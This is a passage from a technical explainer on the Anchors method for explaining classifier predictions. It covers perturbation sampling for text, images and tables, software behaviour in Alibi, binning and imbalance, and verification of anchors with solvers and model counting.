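Unrealistic inputs are also useful because they can separate features that normally occur together. Suppose a classifier responds only to the word "Francisco", and the text says "San Francisco". If "San" is kept, a language model will usually restore "Francisco", so the rule {"San"} can have high precision although the classifier ignores "San". Replacing removed words with the "UNK" token shows which word matters. Unrealistic inputs can also expose failures that realistic ones would miss, such as the question-answering system's answer of "dog" to a question about toenails.

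Estimating how often a rule will hold for next month's reviews requires realistic text, but text that nobody would write may be more useful for learning which words the classifier responds to.

### Superpixels and superimposed pictures

The software first divides a photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Each patch has a predicate, which is true when the patch keeps its original content. To sample from D(z|A), Ribeiro and colleagues leave the patches in A unchanged and lay another picture over the rest.

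Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on a photograph of a beagle that the Inception-V3 network had classified correctly. The anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still gave the label "beagle", with over 90 per cent confidence, to some perturbed pictures that placed these parts underwater, in the sky or on a human body. The dog's legs weren't necessary for the label. The group's 2016 workshop paper has a similar example for the label "zebra". The network gave that label about 95 per cent of the time when the patches in the anchor stayed in place, and the picture didn't have to show four legs or even a head.

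These examples show that the network relies on patterns very different from a person's idea of the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in 2018 that the distribution is "quite unrealistic" and the pictures "admittedly bizarre". They also said that the distribution can't be used to compare explanations across images.

Coverage illustrates that last limitation. If the sampler keeps each patch with probability one half, an anchor of four patches covers one sixteenth of the perturbed pictures, whatever the patches show. That figure doesn't measure how many other photographs the explanation applies to. The predicates refer to particular pixels in one picture, so practically no other photograph satisfies them. With a text anchor, one can at least search a corpus for other texts that satisfy it.

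A simpler option is to fill each removed patch with its own average colour, which Seldon's software does unless the user supplies other pictures. This has a weakness similar to that of the repeated "very". The average colour of a patch of clear sky is almost the same as the sky itself, so replacing the patch barely changes the picture. The anchor can therefore leave out the sky even if the network relies on it.

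Ribeiro and colleagues argue in the 2016 paper that superimposed pictures give more robust explanations than grey or dark patches, even though the results look nothing like real photographs. A random picture adds new shapes and colours that could change the label, so a rule that still holds has been tested more strictly. They don't report a measurement for this claim. The explanation also depends on which pictures are superimposed. If the collection contains many dogs, a removed part of the beagle may be replaced by part of another dog, and the anchor can be shorter than it would be with pictures of buildings.

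### Generated replacements and concepts

Image generators can fill the gaps with plausible content. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, test this with LIME, which removes superpixels in much the same way as Anchors. In their motivating example, a photograph labelled "band-aid", LIME didn't rank the band-aid first with any of the eight flat-colour fills they tried. They observe that flat colours fail when the new colour resembles the old one, or when the outline of the patch reveals what was there. LIME did rank the band-aid first with LaMa, a network that fills in missing parts of pictures.

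To measure realism, they compared 50,000 perturbed pictures with 10,000 real ones using the Fréchet inception distance. The distance measures how much two sets of pictures differ in the patterns of activity they produce inside an image classifier, so lower values mean greater similarity.

| How the removed patches are filled | Distance from real pictures |
|---|---|
| Average colour | 30.5 |
| DeepFill, an older inpainting network | 56.5 |
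| LaMa | 6.7 |

The older generator did worse than a flat colour, so using a generator doesn't guarantee realism. The distance also doesn't measure whether the object is gone. A generator that restored every patch perfectly would score close to zero, but the perturbed pictures would be copies of the original, so every rule would have a precision of 1.

Lindl and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. In a photograph of three rose hips, the removed patches left thin traces of the fruit at their edges, and LaMa used these traces to paint the rose hips back in. Widening each removed area by eight pixels covered the traces, so LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. With Anchors, the narrower mask could have produced a rule without the rose hips, even though the label depended on them. Mask width is therefore another setting that can affect which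 rule Anchors returns.

Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa because it is faster than newer diffusion models, although those produce better pictures. LIME typically needs 1,000 perturbed samples per explanation, so speed matters. It matters at least as much for Anchors, which draws separate samples for each candidate rule.

Another approach replaces the predicates as well as the pixels. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) describes UnCLE, a framework that lets Anchors and three other explanation methods work with concepts. A concept might be an object in a photograph, such as a child or a car, or a topic that a critic would discuss in a film review. A separate model finds the concepts, and a generative model then produces versions of the input with or without each one. The search algorithm, including KL-LUCB, stays the same.

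In a version of the paper from February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether the generated samples included and omitted the concepts they were supposed to. For text, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite 250 sentences from each of four datasets, ten times each. Between 94.7 and 98.1 per cent of the results met the request. For photographs, the image generator Blended Latent Diffusion succeeded 98.1 per cent of the time. Other models checked the results, so any mistakes they made affect these figures.

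Even error rates of 2 to 5 per cent matter here, because an anchor at τ = 0.95 allows only 5 per cent of mismatches. Suppose a concept rule would have a precision of 1 with perfect samples. On fake news, the dataset with the lowest success rate, 5.3 per cent of the samples don't meet the request. If the classifier gave all of those a different label, the measured precision would be 0.947 and the rule would fail. The actual loss is probably smaller, since not every faulty sample changes the label, but the generator's error rate still limits how high the threshold can meaningfully be set.

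Liu and colleagues report that UnCLE improves the four methods' fidelity (how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour) by 56.8 per cent on average. Concepts also make image anchors easier to reuse. A rule that requires a particular group of pixels applies to one photograph, but one that requires a visible wheel can apply to thousands, so its coverage could be measured on a collection of real pictures.

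## Income, recidivism and loan records: precision under perturbation against precision on real data

Anchors perturbs a table row by keeping the features in the rule and replacing all the others with values from another person's record. Ribeiro and colleagues draw these records from a validation dataset. Because the new values for features such as education and occupation come from one real person, they are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the features in the rule.

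### Conditioning and overwriting

The notation D(z|A) suggests conditioning rather than overwriting. Conditioning keeps only the rows that satisfy the rule and uses them unchanged, while overwriting forces the rule's values into any row. The two give the same results when features are independent, as with the coin flips in the earlier examples, but features in real tables are usually related.

Suppose a dataset has 100 people. A classifier predicts a high income for anyone with at least two of three attributes: being a husband, being male and having a degree. The instance has all three, and the rule is "husband".

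| People in the dataset | Number | Prediction | Prediction after overwriting with "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands with a degree | 20 | High | High |
| Husbands without a degree | 20 | High | High |
| Other men with a degree | 5 | High | High |
| Other men without a degree | 15 | Low | High |
| Women with a degree | 15 | Low | High |
| Women without a degree | 25 | Low | Low |

Conditioning uses only the 40 real husbands. They are all men, so the model predicts "high" for all of them, and the rule has precision 1. Overwriting turns all 100 people into husbands, including 40 women. The model still predicts "low" for the 25 women without a degree, so the precision is 0.75 and the rule is not an anchor at τ = 0.95.

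Adding "male" raises the precision under overwriting to 1 by excluding the female husbands that the sampler created, although it excludes no real husband.

Overwriting can also overstate a rule's precision. Suppose that 4 per cent of loan applicants have large debts, but half of the applicants with a degree do, because of student loans. A classifier approves graduates only if they don't have large debts. To test the rule "degree", overwriting gives a degree to random applicants, 96 per cent of whom have no large debts, so the measured precision is 0.96 and the rule can pass as an anchor. Among real graduates the precision is only 0.5, because the classifier refuses the half who have large debts.

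Conditioning can also mislead, because it can give high precision to a rule about a feature the classifier ignores. If a classifier uses only sex, the rule "husband" has precision 1 for a man under conditioning. Under overwriting, its precision is 0.60 in the dataset above, the same as that of the empty rule. Overwriting is therefore better for finding out which features a classifier uses, and conditioning is better for predicting how often a rule will hold for real people.

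Earlier, a rule's precision was written as a weighted average over the draws that meet a new predicate and those that don't. That relation also depends on conditioning, and it fails under overwriting. In the table, the empty rule has precision 0.45, but averaging the overwritten precision of "husband" (0.75, with weight 0.4) with the rate for everyone else (5 out of 60, with weight 0.6) gives 0.35. For the same reason, a search that uses overwriting can't reuse a parent rule's samples for its extensions, though it can with the default text sampler.

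### What the software does

Ribeiro and colleagues describe overwriting in both papers. In the 2018 paper, they fix the rule's predicates and sample the rest of the row. In the 2016 paper, they sample whole rows "except for the features constrained" by the rule.

Seldon's code for Alibi also overwrites values in randomly drawn training rows. It replaces only the rule's features, copying the new values from rows that satisfy the rule. The copied value is always the same for a category such as "husband", but it can be any age in the band if the rule specifies an age band. If the rule fixes both age and weekly hours, the two values come from the same row, so at least that pair belongs to a real person. The R package anchorsOnR from viadee (2019) draws each fixed value separately from any row in the same band, which can pair an age with working hours that nobody of that age has.

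Alibi uses a fallback when too few rows satisfy the rule. Suppose it needs a batch of 100 samples and only 40 rows match. It uses the values from each of the 40 once. For the other 60, it uses rows that match the rule without its last feature, and fills in that feature from any row that meets its condition. If that still isn't enough, it drops more features in the same way and may eventually draw every value separately. For a rule made only of categories, none of this changes the samples, because the copied values are always the same. With several numerical bands, the fallback can create combinations of values that no real person has, and Alibi gives no warning.

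The code prints a warning when no row meets one of the conditions. It then uses the instance's own value for a categorical feature, but for a numerical one it draws from the feature's entire range, which can violate the rule. It makes these replacements only if the remaining conditions match too few rows to fill the batch. Otherwise the feature keeps its random values, and the software in effect tests the rule without that condition. This should be rare, since most instances resemble something in the training data.

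Alibi measures coverage, unlike precision, on real training rows, because it draws those samples with an empty rule and so overwrites nothing. In Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction*, a random forest trained on the Adult data predicts that a woman earns at most $50,000. The anchor is "separated and female", with a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.18, which estimates the share of real people who satisfy the rule. The software estimated the precision on random people it had relabelled as separated women, so the forest may not give the same prediction to 95 per cent of real separated women.

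### Scoring the rules on real people

The 2018 paper includes an experiment that tests rules on unmodified records from three datasets. Adult contains income records. The "rcdv" dataset covers people released from prison in North Carolina, and the task is to predict re-arrest. The "lending" dataset contains loans from the Lending Club website, and a loan is classed as bad if it has a late payment or a default.

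Ribeiro and colleagues split each dataset into three parts. They trained a classifier on one part, found an anchor for each instance in the validation part, and applied each anchor to every row of the test part. A simulated user predicts the classifier's output for a test row only when the anchor's conditions hold. Coverage is the share of test rows for which this user makes a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that match the classifier.

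They repeated this with logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees, and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. For comparison, they simulated two users of LIME. The naive user applies each LIME explanation to every test row. The tuned user makes a prediction only when the linear model gives a probability above a threshold. They chose this threshold so that the average precision equalled that of the anchors.

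| Dataset and classifier | Anchor precision (%) | Anchor coverage (%) | Naive LIME precision (%) | Tuned LIME coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic | 95.6 | 10.7 | 81.0 | 21.6 |
| Adult, trees | 96.2 | 9.7 | 81.0 | 20.2 |
| Adult, network | 95.6 | 7.6 | 79.6 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism, logistic | 95.8 | 6.8 | 76.6 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism, trees | 94.8 | 4.8 | 71.7 | 2.6 |
| Recidivism, network | 93.4 | 1.1 | 65.7 | 1.5 |
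| Lending, logistic | 99.7 | 28.6 | 80.2 | 12.2 |
| Lending, trees | 99.3 | 28.4 | 79.9 | 9.1 |
| Lending, network | 96.7 | 16.6 | 77.0 | 5.4 |

The anchors' average precision is between 93.4 and 99.7 per cent, which is good evidence that, on these datasets, the artificial combinations don't make the rules unreliable. Coverage varies much more, from 1.1 to 28.6 per cent. The loan rules are the broadest, probably because the predictions depend mostly on one feature. For the boosted trees, a credit score of 649 or less is alone enough to predict a bad loan.

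The recidivism rules are narrower. One anchor for a predicted re-arrest requires the person to be male, black and unmarried, with one to five prior offences and a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from the prominence of race and gender that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. Overwriting supports this conclusion better than conditioning would, because fixing a feature that the classifier ignores can't change the precision under overwriting. Under conditioning, race might be in the rule only because it correlates with a feature the classifier uses. A single rule can still contain an irrelevant condition by chance, so it matters that race and gender recur across rules.

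### What an average of 95 per cent says about one rule

A high average precision can hide poor rules. If 90 per cent of the rules have a precision of 0.98 and the rest have 0.74, the average is 0.956, the same as for logistic regression on Adult. Someone given one of the weaker rules would be wrong about a quarter of the time, and nothing in the explanation would indicate this.

Two of the averages are below 95 per cent, although every anchor is supposed to have a precision of at least 0.95 under perturbation. If that precision carried over to the test rows, only sampling error could produce an average of 93.4 per cent, so some rules are probably less precise on real people than on perturbed records. Overwriting is a likely cause, though some rules may also have passed the acceptance test by luck.

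Narrow rules are hard to check individually. A rule that covers 1.1 per cent of 1,000 test rows applies to 11 people, and one mismatch lowers its measured precision to 0.91. A rule with a true precision of 0.95 would still have no mismatches among 11 people 57 per cent of the time. So a user verifying a single narrow rule needs a large dataset or must rely on perturbed samples.

The averages also give each rule the same weight, however many people it covers. Suppose one rule covers 1 per cent of people with precision 1, and another covers 20 per cent with precision 0.9. Their average precision is 0.95, but someone who applied both would be right about 90 per cent of the time, since nearly all the predictions come from the broader rule.

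### The comparison with LIME

The naive LIME user predicts correctly 66 to 81 per cent of the time, well below the anchors' precision. This user makes a prediction for every row, so the comparison shows how much precision the user loses by applying a local explanation everywhere, not how accurate LIME is near the instance.

The tuned user shows how well LIME could do if people knew when to trust it. At the same precision as the anchors, LIME covers more test rows in five of the nine cases, including all three on Adult, and the anchors cover more in the other four. Ribeiro and colleagues see no clear winner and note that the tuning is impossible in practice, because they had to use the test data to choose the thresholds. These ranged from 67 to 91 per cent and often differed greatly between models on the same dataset.

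The comparison came out differently in 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors had higher precision than LIME at every level of coverage, on both Adult and hospital readmissions. There, the simulated LIME user applied an explanation to all records within a set distance of the instance. In 2018, distance thresholds did strictly worse than probability thresholds. The Adult experiments used 400 boosted trees in both years, so the choice of threshold seems to determine which method covers more on that dataset. Anchors still have the advantage of not needing a threshold, because an anchor's conditions determine when it applies.

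A study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course gives some idea of how real people use the explanations. The students saw ten predictions, then tried to predict the classifier's output for ten new records, and could answer "I don't know". They made predictions again after seeing one explanation and once more after seeing a second.

| Explanations seen | Adult: precision (%) | Adult: answered (%) | Recidivism: precision (%) | Recidivism: answered (%) |
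|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 83.1 | 63.5 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 98.1 | 55.4 |
| One anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 97.8 | 24.6 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 63.1 |
| Two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 95.8 | 45.4 |

On Adult, people with one LIME explanation behaved much like the naive user, answering 89 per cent of the questions and getting about a third of those answers wrong. With one anchor, they answered fewer than half of the questions and got all of those right, but their precision fell to 87.4 per cent after a second anchor. For recidivism, one LIME explanation worked as well as one anchor.

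The students also answered more questions than a typical anchor would cover. An average anchor for the boosted trees covers 9.7 per cent of Adult, but students who had seen one answered 43.1 per cent of the questions. Either the anchors in the study were unusually broad or the students also used what they had learned from the ten predictions, so the students' precision may not measure the anchors alone.

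### What a lower threshold buys

In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues varied the precision threshold and plotted the average precision and coverage of the resulting rules on test data. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and lowering the threshold generally increases coverage but reduces precision.

To decide whether this exchange is worthwhile, it helps to look at the additional cases separately. If coverage rises from c₁ to c₂ while precision goes from p₁ to p₂, the precision on the additional cases is

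(c₂ × p₂ − c₁ × p₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

provided that the broader rule includes everyone the narrower one covers. Suppose that lowering τ from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles coverage from 10 to 20 per cent, and that each rule's precision equals its threshold. Out of 1,000 people, the user now predicts 180 correctly and 20 wrongly, instead of 95 and 5. The precision on the additional 100 people is 0.85, which may well be acceptable.

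If coverage rises only to 12 per cent, the precision on the additional 20 people is 0.65, which is not much better than guessing when the two classes are equally common. The reported precision of the new rule is 0.90 in both cases, so readers can't use it to tell the cases apart.

### Choosing a set of rules

On average, a recidivism rule for the boosted trees covers 4.8 per cent of the test cases, so a user who wants to understand the whole model needs several rules. Rules chosen at random can cover the same people, which wastes the user's effort. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use submodular pick, which chooses a fixed number of rules that together cover as many validation rows as possible.

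The procedure starts with the rule that covers the most rows, then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most rows not yet covered. Suppose rule A covers eight rows; rule B covers seven, six of which A also covers; and rule C covers four others. After A, the procedure picks C over B because C adds four new rows and B adds only one.

"Submodular" means that a rule adds no more coverage to a set after other rules have been added than it would have before. This guarantees that the greedy procedure covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) as many rows as the best set of the same size. Finding that best set could require comparing a huge number of combinations.

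With this method, ten rules cover about 50 per cent of the recidivism cases, compared with 4.8 per cent for one average rule. Much of the increase comes from showing ten rules instead of one. Ten rules of average breadth would together cover 39 per cent of cases if they covered them independently, and 48 per cent if they did not overlap at all. The selected rules must therefore be broader than average as well as different from each other. Randomly chosen rules probably overlap more than independent ones would, since similar people get similar explanations, so choosing carefully may help more than these figures suggest.

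In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues found that neither anchors nor LIME had clearly higher coverage with random sets of explanations, but anchors covered more when the selection procedure chose the explanations. Half of the recidivism cases still have no rule, and these may be the cases where the model's behaviour is most complicated.

Two anchors in a set can also conflict, giving different predictions for the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, because both rules have high precision and the procedure favours rules with little overlap. If it happens, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

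Conditioning limits such conflicts because every person covered by both rules is a mismatch for at least one of them. If both rules have a precision of at least 0.95, the overlap can be at most 5 per cent of the sum of their coverages, so two rules that each cover 10 per cent of people can conflict for at most 1 per cent of people. This limit doesn't hold under overwriting, where a rule can have a perturbed precision of 0.96 and be wrong for half of the real people it covers.

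### How bins limit the rules

The Anchors software first divides each numerical feature, such as age or income, into bins, and a rule can use only the cut points between bins as boundaries. Alibi cuts at the quartiles by default, so each of the four bins holds about a quarter of the training rows. Each cut point gives one condition, stating which side of it the instance is on. Two such conditions can combine to form a band.

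A hypothetical classifier approves a loan if the applicant's income is above $42,000. The income quartiles are $30,000, $45,000 and $60,000, and incomes are spread evenly between the lower two. One applicant earns $43,000 and gets the loan. The table shows the most precise rule for each of three ways of choosing the cut points.

| Cut points | Most precise rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
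| Quartiles | Income above $30,000 | 0.733 | 0.75 |
| Deciles | Income above $39,000 | 0.917 | 0.60 |
| One cut at $42,000 | Income above $42,000 | 1 | 0.55 |

The classifier uses a single threshold, yet neither quartiles nor deciles allow an anchor at τ = 0.95. More samples or a wider beam wouldn't help, because no available rule separates $41,000 from $43,000. With quartiles, however, an applicant who earns $50,000 gets the anchor "income above $45,000", which has precision 1 and coverage 0.5. Whether an explanation exists can therefore depend on where the instance lies within its bin.

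The bottom row suggests choosing cut points where the classifier's predictions change. *Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2020) compared two methods that do this with three that don't. Entropy-based cuts, which the Anchors software already offered alongside quartiles and deciles, separate records with different predictions. The paper added a related method, MDLP, named after the minimum description length principle. MDLP makes a cut only if the better separation justifies the added complexity. The paper also added k-means clustering, which groups similar values without using the predictions.

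They tested the methods with four types of classifier on three synthetic datasets and two real ones, Adult and the Titanic passenger records, with τ set to 0.95. Their score is the harmonic mean of precision and normalised coverage, which is the rule's coverage divided by the share of perturbed samples that get the same prediction as the instance. The table gives the results for logistic regression on the two real datasets.

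| Method | Titanic: score | Titanic: conditions | Adult: score | Adult: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.42 | 4.18 | 0.66 | 9.16 |
| MDLP | 0.93 | 2.58 | 0.96 | 8.03 |
| Deciles | 0.33 | 4.72 | 0.66 | 7.89 |
| Quartiles | 0.42 | 3.52 | 0.98 | 6.41 |
| Entropy | 0.42 | 3.52 | 0.66 | 8.23 |

On the Titanic data, MDLP more than doubles the score of every other method and gives the shortest rules. On Adult, quartiles score slightly higher than MDLP and give shorter rules. MDLP's score on Adult also drops to 0.66 for a support vector machine and 0.65 for a random forest, while quartiles stay at 0.98. Across all five datasets, MDLP has the best average rank for every classifier. Delaunay and colleagues attribute the success of MDLP and quartiles to their small number of bins, which makes each condition broader.

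The Titanic scores are the same to two decimals for all four classifiers, so they are closer to one result than four. The score is better suited to ranking the methods than to judging how widely a rule applies. A score of 0.98 requires a normalised coverage of at least 0.96, so the rules would have to cover nearly as many samples as receive that prediction. That is surprising for rules with more than six conditions, and far from the 8 to 11 per cent coverage that Ribeiro and colleagues measured on Adult's test rows.

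Lopardo and colleagues mention a similar method, Minimal Sufficient Rules (Amoukou and Brunel, 2022), which handles continuous features without bins and also works for regression models. In Alibi's implementation of Anchors, a user who knows roughly where the classifier's behaviour changes can choose the percentiles for the cut points, but the same percentiles apply to every numerical feature.

### When one class is rare

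Rules for a rare prediction are harder to find, because most of the replacement values come from people with the other prediction. In Seldon's example, the random forest predicts that a man earns more than $50,000, and the search finds no anchor at τ = 0.95. It instead returns a rule with seven conditions: the person must be white, male, married, a husband, American, over 37 and have a capital loss. This rule has a precision of only 0.71 and a coverage of 0.05.

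Seldon's explanation is that only about a quarter of the people in the dataset are high earners, so the sampler draws too many values typical of low earners. With overwriting, it draws the free features from the whole dataset even when the rule describes a wealthy group. Conditioning would instead draw them from real married men over 37 with capital losses, whose education and jobs may be quite different from the average.

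Seldon suggests balancing the dataset. Suppose the man's rule keeps the prediction for 99 per cent of samples when the free features come from a high earner, and for 62 per cent when they come from a low earner. If one person in four is a high earner, the precision is 0.71. With equal numbers of high and low earners it rises to 0.805, still far below 0.95. The balanced figure also describes a population with twice the real share of high earners.

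Imbalance is probably not the only reason for the failure. The search can add conditions until it has fixed every feature, and then the values taken from other people all come from the same bins. These longer rules also failed, so the bins may be too wide. For example, "capital loss above zero" includes small and large losses, which the forest may treat differently.

For the common class, imbalance has the opposite effect. If a classifier predicts "no default" for 97 per cent of borrowers, the empty rule is an anchor for each of those predictions, but it gives a borrower no information about their own record.

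Ribeiro and colleagues avoided both problems by training on balanced versions of their three datasets. Their coverage and precision figures may therefore not hold for fraud detection or medical screening, where rare predictions are often the ones that most need explaining.

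## Checking sampled rules against exact computation on tree ensembles and small networks

Anchors estimates a rule's precision from samples. Some classifiers are small enough to write as logical formulas, which lets software check a rule against every possible input. Unlike Anchors, this check requires access to the model's internals.

### Searching for a counterexample

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, check rules for boosted trees in this way. They illustrate the method with a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree tests one fact:

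| Class | Fact tested | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model predicts the class with the highest score. A pit viper is venomous and has a tail and a backbone, but no feathers, fins, milk or legs, so "reptile" scores 0.0290 and every other class scores below zero. Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" for this prediction.

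To test it, Ignatiev and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. They give it the following constraints:

1. Each tree contributes the score at the end of the path that the input follows.
2. The score of a class is the sum of the scores from its trees.
3. The input satisfies the rule.
4. "Reptile" does not have the highest score.

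If the solver finds an input that meets all four conditions, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for every possible input. Numerical features need only one true-or-false variable for each cut point in the trees.

The rule for the pit viper has a counterexample in the original dataset. A toad satisfies the rule because it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, but it isn't venomous and has no tail, so "amphibian" scores 0.0079 and "reptile" −0.0445. Birds also satisfy the rule, and their feathers give "bird" a score of 0.2853. A rule that is wrong for every bird should fail the acceptance test, so this may be a failed candidate, which the software returns when nothing passes.

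The solver can also build a rule that has no counterexamples. It starts with every fact about the instance and tries removing each in turn, putting a fact back if its removal allows a counterexample. For the pit viper, this gives "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail". Under these conditions, "reptile" scores at least −0.0445 and every other class at most −0.0537. The rule doesn't mention venom, although venom is the only fact that gives "reptile" a positive score. Replacing "tail" with "venomous" would work equally well, so exact explanations aren't unique either.

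Ignatiev and colleagues repair an anchor by trying to remove the facts outside it first, which tends to preserve its original conditions. In the example, the repair keeps "no milk" and "no fins" but removes the conditions on hair and teeth, because the model never uses those features.

### How many anchors have counterexamples

Ignatiev and colleagues applied the check to five datasets. Three came from the 2018 experiments, and the other two were Compas, which contains criminal defendants' records, and German, which contains credit applications. For each dataset, they trained a model with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, then explained its predictions for every distinct record. The number of distinct records per dataset ranged from 778 to 5,579.

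| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Mean conditions, Anchors | Mean conditions, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The last column gives the length of rules from the removal procedure. The shortest possible exact rules are somewhat shorter, averaging 6.3 conditions for German credit and 3.9 for Adult.

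LIME seems to do better than Anchors on four datasets, but the comparison gives it an advantage. The number of features in a LIME explanation must be set in advance, and Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the length of an exact explanation. LIME's explanations therefore fix more features than most anchors do, so fewer inputs can be counterexamples.

Checking a rule took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average for four datasets and 1.33 seconds for German credit, while Anchors took 0.10 to 0.39 seconds to find a rule. Finding the shortest exact rule for German credit took about a minute.

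### One rule, two measures

Nearly every recidivism anchor has a counterexample. Yet in the 2018 experiments, recidivism anchors for boosted trees correctly predicted the classifier's output for 94.8 per cent of the real people they covered, on average. The two experiments used different models, but the results would be compatible even for the same model, because the solver checks only whether a mismatch exists, not how common it is. A rule that leaves nine features free, each with five possible values, covers nearly two million combinations, and a single mismatch among them refutes it.

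Ribeiro and colleagues claim only "high-probability guarantees". At τ = 0.95, an anchor may be wrong for up to 5 per cent of the samples, so a counterexample doesn't violate the guarantee. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves find it unsurprising that local explanations fail somewhere in the whole input space.

Measuring the share of mismatches doesn't settle the matter, because that share depends on how much weight each input has. Take the exact rule for the pit viper, drop "tail" and relax "no legs" to "not six legs". The new rule fails only for animals that have no tail and aren't venomous. If tails and venom are independent, its precision is

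1 − P(no tail) × P(not venomous)

| How the free facts vary | Animals with a tail | Venomous animals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination counts equally | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| D mostly generates animals with tails | 96% | 10% | 0.964 |
| D mostly generates animals without tails | 40% | 10% | 0.46 |

All three rows use the same model and rule. The rule is an anchor under the second distribution, but its precision is far below the threshold when every input counts equally, and the solver shows that it does not hold for every input. Counting inputs equally can also overstate precision, as the last row shows.

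The difference can be larger when a feature has many rare values. Suppose a lender's model approves good payers only if they work in the private sector, which 96 per cent of applicants do. The other nine types of employment account for the remaining 4 per cent. The rule "good payer" has precision 0.96 when employment varies as it does among applicants, but 0.10 when all ten types are weighted equally.

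Some counterexamples also describe impossible inputs, such as a female husband. A user can exclude these with constraints, but someone has to write them. Other counterexamples remain a problem even though an anchor is only meant to be 95 per cent precise. The toad is a real animal from the dataset, and the wording of an if-then rule gives a reader no reason to expect exceptions.

### Counting the exceptions

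A model counter gives the number of inputs that satisfy a formula, without listing them. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, use one to calculate precision as

inputs that satisfy the rule and get the instance's prediction / inputs that satisfy the rule

They apply this to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Each neuron outputs 1 when the number of inputs that match its weights reaches a threshold, a condition that can be written as a logical formula. Even small networks produce large formulas. Theirs have three internal blocks and an average of 25 neurons per layer, and the formula for the recidivism network has 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses.

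Narodytska and colleagues compare the anchors' precision with these counts on the Adult, lending and recidivism datasets, first over all combinations of features and then only near the instance. They conclude that the anchors are fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain large discrepancies, since the acceptance test limits it. The change of distribution probably explains more. Narodytska and colleagues add that ordinary sampling could efficiently measure precision over all combinations, but that model counting is needed when constraints restrict the inputs.

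The counts are approximate. With the settings they use, each count has at least an 80 per cent probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. They report that errors in practice are much smaller, at about 3.7 per cent. Even so, if both counts in the fraction were off by that much in opposite directions, a precision of 0.95 could come out as 0.88. The counts are therefore accurate enough to expose a very poor rule but not to distinguish a precision of 0.93 from one of 0.96. Counting the mismatches instead would reduce the error in the precision, because the same count errors would change a mismatch share of 0.05 to at most 0.054, which gives a precision of 0.946.

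*Hard to Explain* (2024) proposes counting only inputs that a separate function classifies as belonging to the data distribution. This removes impossible combinations but still weights common and rare inputs equally. Measuring an anchor's precision would require weighting each input by its probability under D.

Counting tools have improved since 2019. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) produce fully certified results for 86 per cent of their counting queries, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method. Their queries test whether predictions stay the same when the input changes slightly, not whether anchors are precise, but both tasks need the same kind of count.

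### Robust explanations for text

A guarantee against every possible replacement is too strict for text. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021), the smallest guaranteed explanation for a ten-word review of a *Lord of the Rings* film is the entire review, even when each word's embedding can move only a short distance.

They therefore limit the replacements. For each word, they find the k closest words in the embedding space and draw the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. An explanation is robust if the prediction stays the same when the words outside it move anywhere within their boxes. Their method returns the robust explanation with the lowest cost, which is the shortest one if every word has the same cost.

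One of their two algorithms uses counterexamples to build an explanation. Suppose a candidate explanation for "This movie is not bad" fails when "movie" and "bad" change. Any robust explanation must contain at least one of those words. If another candidate fails when only "not" changes, the explanation must also contain "not". The algorithm picks a set of words, such as {"not", "bad"}, that minimizes the objective function while meeting these requirements, and sends it to a program that verifies neural networks. If the program finds another counterexample, the algorithm adds a requirement and tries again. If it finds none, the explanation is robust and optimal under that objective.

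La Malfa and colleagues prove that a robust explanation has precision 1 under any distribution that stays inside the boxes. The converse doesn't hold, and the difference is large in practice. They computed anchors using replacements from a language model, then tested them with k = 15 for fully connected networks and k = 25 for convolutional ones.

| Network and dataset | Average precision of the anchors | Robust anchors |
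|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

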